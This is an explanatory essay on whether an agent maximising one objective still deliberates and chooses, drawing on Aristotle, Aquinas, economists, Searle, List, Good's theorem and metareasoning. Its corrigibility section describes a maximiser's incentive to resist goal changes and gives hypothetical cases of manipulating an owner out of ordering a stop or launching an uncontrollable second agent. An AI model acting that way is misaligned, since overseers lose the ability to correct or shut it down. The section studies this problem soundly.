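# Deliberation and choice among means for an agent that maximises a single objective

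## What are ends, means, maximising and deliberation?

Deliberation is reasoning about what to do that ends in a choice. For example, a patient might deliberate about whether to have an operation, or a general about where to pitch camp. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked what this kind of reasoning can settle. In decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, the standard rule is to choose the action that can be expected to produce the most of what you value. If an agent values only one thing, it is hard to see what this rule leaves for it to decide.

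An agent that maximises a single objective still has to decide what to do, even if anyone who knew what it wanted and believed could predict its action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* describes one common way of contrasting theoretical and practical reasoning. Theoretical reasoning explains what has happened or predicts what will, while practical reasoning starts from a set of options, none of which the agent has yet taken, and is about which to take. An observer with a good record of a courier's habits can predict tomorrow's route without deliberating about anything, but the courier still has to choose one.

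### Ends and means

An end is what an agent wants for its own sake. A means is something the agent does that brings about an end or constitutes it. Aristotle gives the classic account of how deliberation relates to the two in *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book III, chapter 3: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. Each takes the end for granted and reasons backwards from it. If several means would do, the doctor looks for the one that produces health most easily and best. If only one would do, the doctor asks how to get it, then how to get whatever that requires, and so on back to something the doctor can do now. Aristotle compares this to analysing a construction in geometry, where the last step of the analysis is the first step of the drawing.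 If a step proves impossible, as when the plan needs money and there is none, people give up the search.

Aristotle also says that people deliberate only about things they can affect, and only when there is some doubt about how to do them. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, because nobody can move them, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. People don't deliberate about how to write the letters of the alphabet, and they deliberate more about navigation than about gymnastics, because navigators have worked out their art less exactly.

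"Means" is a slightly misleading translation of what Aristotle wrote. As Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, points out, the Greek phrase is closer to "things toward ends", or things that conduce to them. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two different relations under that phrase. A drug relieves pain by causing the relief, and the relief is a separate event from taking the drug. Other things count in themselves as realising the end, partly or wholly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) has a good pair of examples: flicking a switch causes the room to light up, but playing one measure of a sonata doesn't cause the playing of the sonata, it is part of it. (That article counts some looser relations too, such as registering for a conference one wants to attend, or doing something that has only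 a chance of helping.)

The difference matters when an end is large and vague, such as a flourishing life. Suppose someone wants to flourish and wonders whether honour belongs in a flourishing life. If parts of an end count as things "toward" it, this person is deliberating in Aristotle's sense, even though the question seems to be about the end itself. Philosophers call reasoning that settles what a vague end amounts to "specification". Cammack reports that most recent scholars read Aristotle as allowing it. One motive is to avoid attributing to Aristotle the view that our ends come from mere desire and that reason plays no part in setting them.

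Cammack thinks they have misread the text. If deciding what counts as the end is already deliberation about things toward the end, then "deliberation about the end" refers to nothing, and it is hard to see why Aristotle kept insisting on the distinction. Cammack also observes that Aristotle describes inquiries into happiness with the verbs for considering, searching and defining, never the one for deliberating. On this reading people do reason about ends, but that reasoning isn't deliberation, which covers only practical matters within the agent's power. The point about the verbs is a strong argument about how to read Aristotle. It changes less in substance than it may seem to, since both sides agree that people can think intelligently about what flourishing consists in and disagree over whether Aristotle's word for deliberation covers that thinking.

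The dispute hardly arises for an agent with one exactly stated objective. A courier that wants parcels delivered, for example, has no vague end to specify, because what counts as success is clear before it sets out. Each delivered parcel is part of its end, and the drive is a cause of the delivery.

### Maximising a single objective

A single objective is one quantity that alone determines how an agent ranks every outcome. It might be parcels delivered, or pleasure, as it was for Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians. Since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, an agent that ranks outcomes this way has complete preferences, which means that for any two options it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Its preferences are also transitive, so if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it prefers *x* to *z*. Without transitivity, there may be no best option. If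 an agent prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b* and *a* to *c*, then whichever of the three it takes, it prefers another.

A maximiser is an agent that always takes an action it ranks at least as high as any other open to it. The phrase "at least as high" is there for a reason. If *X* is the set of actions open to the agent, its best actions are

$$\text{Best}(X)=\{x\in X : x \text{ ranks at least as high as every } y \in X\}.$$

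When *X* is finite and the ranking is complete and transitive, this set has at least one member. If it has more than one, a maximiser may take any of them.

Most actions don't have a certain outcome, so a ranking of outcomes has to become a ranking of actions somehow. Decision theorists break the problem into the acts open to the agent, the states of the world that it can't control, and the outcome that each act would have in each state. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, outcomes are the objects of non-instrumental preference and acts the objects of instrumental preference, which is Aristotle's distinction again, more or less. The standard way to get from one to the other is expected utility. In the notation of Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, the expected utility of an act $A_i$ is

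$$EU(A_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(S_j)\cdot u(O_{ij}),$$

where $p(S_j)$ is the probability the agent gives to state $S_j$, and $u(O_{ij})$ is the utility, a number measuring value, of the outcome that the act has in that state. In words: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Thoma's example is a decision about whether to spend a year living on a boat. The boat is seaworthy with probability 0.5, and the year is worth 200 if it is and 20 if it isn't, so going to sea has an expected utility of 110. Staying at home is worth 100 either way. The theory recommends the boat.

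Suppose a courier agent cares only about how many parcels it delivers. Route A delivers 10 for sure. Route B delivers 20 if a road is open, which has probability 0.6, and none otherwise.

| | Road open (0.6) | Road shut (0.4) | Expected parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Route B | 20 | 0 | 12 |

Route B delivers an expected 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12 parcels, which is more than 10, so a courier that maximises expected parcels takes Route B. It will deliver nothing four times in ten, but its choice will still have been correct by its own standard.

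There is an assumption hidden in that table. Saying that the courier prefers more parcels to fewer does not yet tell us which route it takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. Give utility 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet, and taking the umbrella wins by 5 to 4. Change the numbers to 8, 4 and 2, which keeps the outcomes in the same order, and leaving it at home wins by 4.4 to 4. The same thing can happen to the courier. If its utility were the square root of the number of parcels, 20 would still beat 10 and 10 would still beat nothing, but Route A would come out at about 3.16 and Route B at about 2.68, and the courier would play safe. So the example needs a stipulation, which is that the courier's utility simply is the number of parcels, with the twentieth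 counting for as much as the first. (Doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, would make no difference. Only the relative sizes of the gaps matter.)

An agent that maximises one number need not want only one thing. Bentham took utility to be pleasure, but contemporary decision theorists usually treat it as a measure of preference, whatever the preference is for. Someone who cares about friendship, knowledge and the welfare of strangers, and who trades these off consistently enough, also has a utility function. Thoma notes that expected utility theory does not prescribe what ends anyone should have. The courier maximises one number and wants only one thing, but plenty of agents that maximise one number might want many things. Conclusions about creatures that want only pleasure, for example, need not apply to them.

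Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents ought to maximise at all. Some think that a perfectly rational person can knowingly settle for a good enough outcome when a better one is available, or can give extra weight to avoiding the worst case. These are objections to maximising as a standard for people, so they don't apply to the courier, which is defined as a maximiser.

### Three things that "room to deliberate" can mean

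People who say that a maximiser has no room to deliberate may mean any of three things, some more plausible than others.

If they mean that only one action is possible for it, that is false of the courier, which can drive down either road. As Cammack reconstructs it, deliberation in Aristotle's sense requires at least two options that the agent could carry out, and the courier has these even though one is clearly better. Aristotle discusses a captain who throws the cargo overboard in a storm to save the ship and crew. He says that any sensible person would do the same, but that the captain still has the power to do it or not.

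Or they may mean that the agent already knows which action is best. Sometimes it does, but the courier doesn't know that Route B is better until it has multiplied 20 by 0.6. Until then, it has the kind of doubt that Aristotle thought deliberation needs. An agent can have no doubt about what to do and still be unsure how things will turn out. After the calculation, the courier still doesn't know whether the road is open, but it knows which route to take because the expected-utility formula already accounts for that uncertainty.

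An agent can also do the best thing without having worked anything out. Thoma distinguishes between expected utility theory as a guide that an agent consults while deciding and as a standard by which someone else judges the action afterwards. A courier that took Route B out of habit would meet the standard without deliberating.

The remaining claim is that the objective and the facts, including the probabilities, leave only one action eligible. This is true for the courier as described, because Route B is the only member of the best set. But if the chance that the road is open were 0.5 instead of 0.6, both routes would be worth exactly 10. A maximiser could then take either, and further calculation with the same numbers would not give it a reason to favour one. Taking one option when no reason favours it over another equally eligible one is called picking. An agent might also have more than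 one eligible action because some of its options are unranked, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor values them equally. This can't happen to an agent that scores every option in parcels.

The three kinds of room are partly independent. Once the courier has done the sum at 0.6, it has two possible actions and no doubt about which is better, and its objective allows only that one. At 0.5, it also has no doubt after doing the sum, because it knows that both routes are equally good.

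### Corrigibility

Suppose the courier is on its way down Route B and its owner radios it to stop. The courier can stop, so it has room in the same sense that the sea captain did. But whether stopping is eligible depends on what the objective counts, which in this case is parcels.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced a term for the disposition that the owner would like the courier to have. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four things that this requires at a minimum:

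1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems and new agents.

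This requires much more than stopping when told to. A courier that would stop on its owner's order, but has persuaded the owner never to give one, fails the second condition. A courier that stops, but only after sending out a second van that takes no orders, fails the fourth. Some later work focuses on a narrower property, shutdownability. A shutdownable agent shuts down when asked and doesn't try to influence whether anyone asks. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that has this property and still pursues its goals competently.

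The question matters for designed agents because, as Soares and colleagues argue, programmers are unlikely to specify a complicated goal perfectly at the first attempt and so will need to be able to change it. An agent that maximises the original goal will usually rate such a change as a loss by that goal. This gives it an incentive to prevent the change, even if it understands that its programmers meant something else.

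Thorstad objects that an artificial agent's final goals may be rich and broad, and may include respect for human preferences. Staying switched on could then serve some of those goals and frustrate others. It is also disputed whether "maximising" correctly describes such agents.

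## If the objective is fixed, is the action already settled?

The argument that a maximiser has nothing to choose needs four premises. The courier from the earlier example fits all of them:

1. The agent's objective ranks every outcome. (More parcels are better than fewer.)
2. The agent's beliefs link each action to its possible outcomes, so the ranking of outcomes yields a ranking of actions. (Route A is worth 10 parcels and Route B an expected 12.)
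3. One action comes out best. (Route B.)
4. The agent always takes the best action.

So the courier takes Route B, and there is nothing left for it to choose.

The premises limit choice in different ways. Premise 1 rules out unranked options and premise 3 rules out ties, so together they leave only one eligible action. Premise 2 removes doubt about which action is best, but only for an agent that has already combined its beliefs with its objective. It isn't obvious that any premise removes the agent's ability to perform some other action. Under premise 4, the courier never takes Route A when Route B is better, but the conclusion seems to require that the courier be unable to take it.

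It is easy to slide from "never" to "can't" here because something nearby really is necessary. Let *M* stand for "the courier is a maximiser", *R* for "Route B ranks highest" and *T* for "the courier takes Route B". Then it is true by definition that

$$\Box\big((M\wedge R)\rightarrow T\big),$$

where the box means "necessarily". But $\Box T$ doesn't follow from this, even if *M* and *R* are both true. They would have to be necessary too. So a defender of the argument has to add that the courier can do nothing about being a maximiser with these beliefs. That is plausible, since the courier never chose to care about parcels, but it is an extra premise, and people disagree about how much it proves.

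### Aquinas on the better option

Thomas Aquinas considered a similar argument in the thirteenth century, in the *Summa Theologiae* (I-II, question 13, article 6; in CCEL's English text, *Whether man chooses of necessity or freely?*). The third objection begins with a hungry man who has equally appetising food at an equal distance on either side. He moves towards neither, because nothing draws him more to one than to the other. If he can't choose an option that is only as good as the alternative, he is even less able to choose one that looks worse. So he necessarily chooses the option that looks better. Since every choice is of something that seems better in some way, every choice is necessary.

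Aquinas answers that people will only happiness of necessity. It is the perfect good, so reason can find nothing lacking in it, and nobody can will to be unhappy. Any particular good lacks something. Someone offered a well-paid job can think about the pay or about the commute, and so can see the job as something to take or to avoid. Like Aristotle, Aquinas holds that we choose means and not the end, so choice is always among particular goods and is therefore free. If two things are equal in one respect, the hungry man can still consider another respect in which one of them is better.

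This doesn't help the courier. It scores routes only by the expected number of parcels, so Route A has no other attractions for it to consider. Aquinas also says that an end doesn't always necessitate a means, because there may be another way to reach it. This is true of happiness if there are many ways to be happy. But the courier wants the *highest* expected number of parcels, and only Route B offers that. Aquinas's defence of human choice depends on people being able to see more than one kind of merit in their options.

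In another, more useful reply, Aquinas says that reasoning about what to do can reach a conclusion that is necessary only on a condition, as in "If he runs, he is in motion." A man who is running must be moving, but he doesn't have to be running. This is the difference between $\Box((M\wedge R)\rightarrow T)$ and $\Box T$.

### Is solving a problem the same as choosing?

Two twentieth-century economists thought that the maximisers in economics textbooks don't choose anything, and concluded that the textbooks were wrong about people.

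The British economist G.L.S. Shackle traced the problem partly to determinism, the doctrine that earlier states of the world fix every later one. He wrote that if the future already exists and is merely waiting to appear, "then it seems idle to speak of choice" (quoted in Earl and Littleboy 2014, *Possibility versus Probability*). According to *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle*, he also criticised the logic of choice because economists tacitly assume that orderly thought can always discover the right conduct, and so cannot understand the parts of human enterprise where disorder is essential.

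*How Economists Can Accept Shackle's Critique of Economic Doctrines* (Kay, 1999) reports that Shackle required a real choice to make a difference to how events unfold. In one sense the courier's choice does, because the number of parcels that arrive depends partly on the route. But Shackle wanted more. *Shackle's Enquiry Into Choice* (Nistico', 2022) describes his agents as people who inject something new into history, and the courier's decision contains nothing that wasn't already implicit in its objective and beliefs. If choosing requires that kind of novelty, the courier doesn't choose, though many ordinary human choices would fail the same test.

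According to Essential Scholars (2023), James Buchanan, an American economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1986, held that if you know for certain that a peach will satisfy you more than a pear, "choosing" the peach is purely mechanical. He had already said much the same in a 1963 address. Alain Marciano, in Econlib's *A Liberty Classics Book Review of What Should Economists Do?*, explains that Buchanan thought people who are certain of what they want face only a computational problem, which a computer or an outside observer could solve for them. On this view, economists who study such problems have become applied mathematicians.

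I doubt that the computer matters much.

An accountant can work out which of two mortgages will cost a couple less, but the couple still has to decide whether to sign the cheaper one.

Buchanan's later work contains a better reason for separating choosing from maximising. On Rizzo's reading in *James M. Buchanan* (2013), Buchanan thought that people have no well-defined objectives before they choose. They work out what they want while deciding, and the choice is the last stage of that process. Someone writing a living will, for example, may have no preference about being kept on a ventilator and have to form one.

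Some experimental evidence suggests that people's preferences are less settled than the textbooks suppose. Rizzo describes experiments with two bets, one paying $100 with probability 0.08 and the other $10 with probability 0.8. Each has an expected value of $8. People put a higher price on the first bet, but when they have to pick one they take the second. An agent that used one fixed ranking both to price bets and to choose between them wouldn't do both. Still, these results show only that how someone asks a question affects the answer. Buchanan's claim that people *create* their preferences goes well beyond that.

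Rizzo also distinguishes two things that economists mean by a utility function, and the argument against choice works with only one of them. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, the function summarises what the agent does, or would do, with each set of options. It doesn't cause the choices, so it can't have settled them beforehand. For John Hicks and R.D.G. Allen, it describes preferences in the agent's mind, which may exist before the choice and help to produce it. Premise 1 has to be about preferences of this kind, which the courier has by stipulation. Buchanan denies that people have them, but this is a reply only to the argument about people and doesn't affect the one about the courier.

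### Searle's gap

The philosopher John Searle disputes a different step, from having reasons to acting on them. In *Rationality in Action*, Searle (2001) argues that beliefs and desires tend to cause actions directly only when the actions are irrational, as when someone is in the grip of an addiction. In most rational action, there is a gap between the desire and the decision.

Searle (2010), in *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, describes where people experience this gap. A voter weighs the candidates without feeling that the considerations force a decision. After deciding, the voter still has to go and vote. Anyone who sets out to learn French or swim the English Channel has to keep making an effort until it's done. Searle thinks nobody can decide anything without presupposing such a gap. If a waiter offers you pork or veal, you can't reply that you are a determinist and will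 wait to see what you decide. Even if you refused to choose, you would have to take yourself to be refusing freely.

If Searle is right, an agent whose ranking directly caused its action would be more like the addict than like a reasonable person. That conclusion is odd in the case of the courier, which always does what its reasons support.

There are also doubts about whether the gap exists. Metapsychology's review, *Rationality in Action*, objects that experiencing a gap isn't a good enough reason to believe in one. Perhaps one of our many combinations of belief and desire did cause the action, and we feel that we could have done otherwise because a different combination might have moved us. Another review of the book, Tuomela's *Rationality in Action* (2002), considers someone who intends to air a room and opens the window. Tuomela argues that once the intention is included, the agent's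 whole motivational state can be a sufficient cause of the action on that occasion, even if there is no general law that people in that state always open windows.

Searle concedes that we can't infer that we have free will from the fact that we can't help presupposing it, and that determinism seems overwhelmingly likely to be true given what we now know. That leaves only his description of how deciding feels to people, which is weak evidence that an agent without the feeling doesn't choose.

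### List's reply: irrational options are still possible

Aquinas, Shackle, Buchanan and Searle all defend human choice by arguing that people differ from the courier. The philosopher Christian List defends choice for maximisers too. In *Decision theory presupposes free will* (2024), he argues that a theory of which option is best makes sense only if the agent could take the other options.

List says that free will requires three things:

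- **Intentional agency.** The agent interacts with its surroundings in an intelligible, goal-directed way.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its intentional mental states, and not just physical processes beneath them, cause its actions.

List takes these to be jointly sufficient as well as necessary, and the 2024 paper concentrates on the first two.

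The case for alternative possibilities uses the decision trees that decision theorists draw. A tree has nodes, where someone has to choose, and branches for the options. List treats each complete path through the tree as a possible world. At a given node, one world is accessible from another if the two share the same path up to that node. Something is possible there if it holds on at least one accessible path. In symbols, for a path *w* and a node *n* on it,

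$$w\models\Diamond_n\varphi \iff v\models\varphi \text{ for some path } v \text{ that matches } w \text{ up to } n.$$

The courier's tree has one node, at the depot, and a branch for each route. Both paths are the same up to the depot, so it is possible for the courier to take Route A from there, even if Route B is the rational choice.

List then asks what would become of decision theory if only one branch were ever possible. As advice, it would be pointless if the menu had just one option, and if the menu had more, people might be told that they ought to do something they can't. As a theory of what people do, its usual hypothesis is that whenever an agent can choose between several options, it chooses one that it most prefers. Without alternatives, this would have to become roughly that whenever an agent falsely *appears* to have several options, the only possible one is one that it most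 prefers. List doubts that this explains anything, and points out that one would also have to say to whom the agent appears to have these options.

If agents had no alternatives to what they do, the evidence about their choices would change too. Suppose an experimenter offers Alice an apple, a banana and a coconut, and she takes the apple. Offered just the banana and the coconut, she takes the banana. Normally this is a record of what she did with two objective menus. Without alternatives, each menu only lists what somebody wrongly believed were her options, so the experimenter can't observe her choices without knowing about those beliefs. It also becomes hard to explain how Alice and Bob could face the same choice if she takes an apple and he takes a banana, since they would have had no options in common.

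List infers from this that we have provisional reasons to think the alternatives are real. Physicists believe in gravity because their best explanations require it, and List thinks the sciences of human behaviour should follow the same standard.

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa had raised a difficulty for any view like this. A rational agent notices regularities in its own behaviour, so when it deliberates it may have to consider possibilities that it knows won't come about. List, who doesn't drink alcohol, replies that anyone who knows this can predict that List won't order a beer in a bar. List could still order one, though it would be irrational given List's preferences. List calls this a *rational* prediction, because it identifies the option that makes sense for the agent. A prediction of an eclipse is *nomological*, because nothing else can happen given the laws of nature and the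 present state of the solar system. On this view, premise 4 supports a rational prediction that the courier will take Route B, but the courier could still take Route A.

### Does a perfect maximiser have these options?

List's definition of possibility holds fixed only the path up to the node, so everything else can vary, including whether the courier does what it ranks highest. A narrower definition would also hold fixed that the courier wants parcels, gives the open road a probability of 0.6 and takes the best action. Route B would then be the only accessible path. Both definitions are coherent, and nothing in the logic favours one over the other. The critics seem to have the narrower one in mind, because their objection is that the choice follows from what the agent is already like.

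The teetotaller example makes List's wider definition look natural because people do lapse. List might order a beer out of curiosity, or to annoy someone who had predicted he wouldn't. The courier can't lapse and still be a perfect maximiser. One could answer that it is able to take Route A, just as a strict vegetarian is able to eat a steak, and that if it did, it would turn out not to have been a perfect maximiser. This seems right if "maximiser" describes what the courier does. It is less convincing if the courier is built so that it can't fail to maximise unless it malfunctions.

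List's position allows for that second case. List grants that predictability would threaten free will if we could replace explanations in terms of goals and choices with purely mechanical ones, and then predict behaviour from laws. For people this is a distant prospect. But suppose the courier is a simple machine, and an engineer can tell from its program and stored numbers that it will take Route B. The engineer doesn't need to think of it as having options, so it may well fail List's test. A more complicated maximiser, whose behaviour nobody could explain without mentioning its goals, would pass. Both machines maximise, so the difference lies in the kind of explanation that works for each.

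List may also be too quick to set aside weaker senses of "possible". Someone could say that Route A is possible for the courier because it would drive down Route A if it chose to, whereas it wouldn't fly over the traffic whatever it chose. In this sense, the courier has a menu of options, and an experimenter can record what it chooses from that menu, even if its choice is determined.

This reading is compatibilist, meaning that it allows an action to be free even if it was determined, provided the right sort of thing determined it. Peacock (2011), in *The capacity to choose*, applies the idea to a shopper with $100,000. The shopper can't spend more than that, but within the limit is free to buy whatever they most prefer, because only their own preferences determine the purchase. Thomas Hobbes similarly took freedom to be the absence of external impediments. By this standard, the courier chooses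 Route B if both roads are open to it, but not if its owner has locked the steering.

Incompatibilists deny that a determined action can be free. Peacock discusses the economist Tony Lawson, who argues that if preferences dictate what a shopper buys, the shopper has no real choice even within the budget. Searle agrees that compatibilism doesn't solve the problem, and says it changes the subject to how we use the word "free". The question is whether any other action was open to the agent given all the causes, and pointing out that some of those causes were inside the agent doesn't answer it.

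Incompatibilists and compatibilists both have something awkward to explain. Peacock thinks a theory of choice should make sense of someone who says "I didn't have any choice" by distinguishing that person from people who did. If determinism is true, an incompatibilist has to say that nobody has ever had a choice. A compatibilist has to explain why building an agent to want only parcels is so different from locking its steering. The incompatibilist objects to determinism rather than to maximising, so would consider a determined agent with ten conflicting goals just as unfree, and might consider an undetermined agent free even if it reliably took the best option.

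### What a deliberator has to presume

An agent might deliberate whether or not its options are open in the incompatibilist's sense. What does it have to believe about them? Philosophers such as Richard Taylor and Peter van Inwagen have held that anyone who deliberates must assume that nothing yet determines what they will do. A determinist who deliberates would then be inconsistent. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, argues that deliberators assume something weaker. To regard an action as open, an agent must presume two things:

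- **Efficacy.** It would perform the action if and only if it chose to.
- **Contingency.** No set of its own beliefs settles whether it will perform the action.

Kapitan's example is Nadia, who goes into an ice cream shop. She believes she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste, fears it would give her a rash, and believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. So she doesn't regard chocolate as open, and doesn't deliberate about it. Suppose an astrologer has also convinced her that the stars have already ruled out one of the 32 other flavours, without telling her which. On the view Kapitan opposes, she can no longer deliberate properly, because she no longer thinks every choice is undetermined. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because Nadia is hungry, she knows what she likes, and thinking it over is still the way to get a good ice cream.

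Similarly, a determinist can believe that whatever she does is already determined without believing, of any particular action, that she is determined to do it. The courier can likewise believe that it will take whichever route is best without yet believing that it will take Route B. Once the courier has worked out that Route B is best, Route A is like Nadia's chocolate, in that the courier would take it if it chose to but knows that it won't choose to.

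Nadia thinks the stars have settled something, whereas a courier that understands itself knows that its own beliefs, together with the fact that it maximises, settle which route it will take, even before it has worked out which. Read strictly, Kapitan's contingency condition then fails for both routes and the courier can't deliberate about either, which can't be right, since it still has to find out which is better. The natural repair is to require only that the agent hasn't yet concluded what it will do. Kapitan has a similar condition, that a deliberator presumes it has no belief yet about whether it will perform the action. If this condition replaces the stricter one, both routes are open to the courier when it starts comparing them, and Route A closes when it reaches the answer.

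## What is there for a maximiser to work out?

The courier takes Route B because it thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the road is open. If it could find out before leaving, it would do better. It would take Route B when the road was open and deliver 20 parcels, and take Route A when the road was shut and deliver 10. Before it hears the answer, this plan is worth

$$0.6\times 20+0.4\times 10=16$$

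parcels, compared with 12 for setting off down Route B without asking. So the courier should be willing to give up as many as 4 parcels to find out. Knowing exactly what it wants doesn't help it learn which roads are open, and it still has to do its own arithmetic and discover what its options are. (Some agents are also unsure what their objective is, but the courier isn't one of them.)

### Why free information is worth having

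In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to lose by getting free information before it chooses. If *e* ranges over the possible answers to a question and *a* over the acts open to the agent, then

$$\sum_e p(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_e p(e)\,EU(a\mid e).$$

The left side is the value of hearing the answer and then choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. An agent that hears the answer can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. It gains if there is some chance of an answer that would make another act better. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. Suppose the US government wants to maximise total income after tax. If it gives each state the tax regime that is best for that state, the total will be at least as high as under any single national regime.

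The gain from a forecast can be zero. If the courier hears a forecast that is right eight times in ten, its plan is worth 14 parcels. If the forecast is right only six times in ten, the plan is worth 12, the same as with no forecast. Even when this weaker forecast is "shut", the chance that the road is open is still 0.5, so Route B is only as good as Route A.

Good wasn't the first to have the idea. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson gave another in a 1931 paper, according to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024).

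Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the assumptions behind the proof. One is that getting the information doesn't affect anything that matters to the decision. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment and uses it up by lighting it to check. The agent must also expect to revise its beliefs properly and then act on them. Ulysses can't expect this, because he knows that the sirens' song will convince him that the rocks are harmless, so he is right to avoid hearing it. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a more everyday exception: someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense should turn down a free plot summary. This exception doesn't apply to the courier, which counts only parcels.

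Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is harder to dismiss. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. If you look, you can tell where it is pointing only to within one place. Someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd place and the other pays $1 if it is at an even place. Without looking, you should buy neither. Now suppose the hand is at 53 and you look. You can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand is, looking leads you to buy the losing bet. You know this beforehand, so you shouldn't look. The example depends on your not knowing exactly what your evidence is. If you knew that your evidence was "52, 53 or 54", you could infer that the hand was at 53. Philosophers disagree about whether you can fail to know what your evidence is. Ahmed and Salow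 don't claim to settle this, but they think a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on the answer.

The theorem also depends on the agent's decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Causal decision theorists evaluate an act by what it is likely to cause, and take both boxes because their choice can't change what is inside. Evidential decision theorists evaluate an act by what they would expect on learning that they had done it, so they take only the closed box. Skyrms points out that they would presumably refuse a free look inside it before choosing. After looking, they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both would be evidence that the closed box was empty.

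Skyrms argues that the theorem does hold in causal decision theory. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this with cases in which a predictor has arranged the prizes according to whether you will look. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. The courier has precise probabilities and nobody is predicting what it will do, so it should listen to any free forecast.

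### When to stop thinking

An agent can have all the information it needs and still not know what to do. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) begins with a puzzle from the statistician L. J. Savage. According to expected utility theory, you should act on everything that follows logically from what you know. So if you have to bet on a remote digit of π, you should calculate it, even if this costs more than you could win. In a similar example from Lipman, you can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The number is written down in front of you, but with only a pencil and paper, you probably won't be able to tell which option is better.

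One solution is to treat the result of a calculation you haven't done as something you are uncertain about, like the state of the road. Then you can ask whether finding it out is worth the cost. The computer scientists Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used this approach in a program that played the board game Othello. In the simplest case, where the agent will do at most one more computation *c* before acting, the value of that computation is

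$$\text{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a EU(a\mid\text{result of }c)\Big]-\max_a EU(a)-\text{cost}(c).$$

The value of a computation is the expected gain from Good's theorem minus a penalty for thinking. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) also counts the benefits and penalties of any further computations the agent would then do. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same rule to how much a language model should reason before it answers.

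Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved a limit on how much thinking this rule allows. If every computation reduces the agent's utility by the same amount, the expected number that an optimal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. For the courier, perfect information is worth 4 parcels. If each computation delays it enough to lose a tenth of a parcel, the expected number is at most 40.

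That is a limit on the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. The agent can run simulations of the uncertain option, each of which takes little compute. Whenever it has seen as many successes as failures, its beliefs are the same as at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. The agent will therefore occasionally use more compute than the decision was worth, without making a mistake at any step.

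Looking only one computation ahead is much easier, but it can make an agent stop deliberating too soon. Suppose the courier can consult two independent forecasters, each right six times in ten like the earlier one, and loses a tenth of a parcel for each consultation. One forecast alone has no value, so a courier that looks one step ahead won't consult either forecaster. But if both say "shut", the chance that the road is open falls to 0.4, Route B is worth only 8 parcels, and the courier should switch to Route A. This happens 24% of the time and saves 2 parcels, so consulting both gains 0.48 parcels on average and loses only 0.2. Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption doesn't hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

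Choosing what to think about can itself be very difficult. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company with delivery trucks in three cities and a few hours in which to improve their routes. It knows exactly how much it would save by spending any given time on each city. With five hours, it does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, but with six it should spend them all on the third. The paper proves that problems like this are NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe no algorithm can solve all of them quickly. Even if a maximiser knows the rule for when to stop, it therefore usually has to use an approximation.

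### Deciding how long to decide

If the courier has to decide how long to compare routes, it could also spend time deciding how to decide that, and so on. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of saving for retirement, where you can choose an amount, or first choose a method for choosing an amount, or first choose a way of selecting methods. In practice people stop somewhere, and Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* describes the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop there. The economist Frank Knight concluded in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

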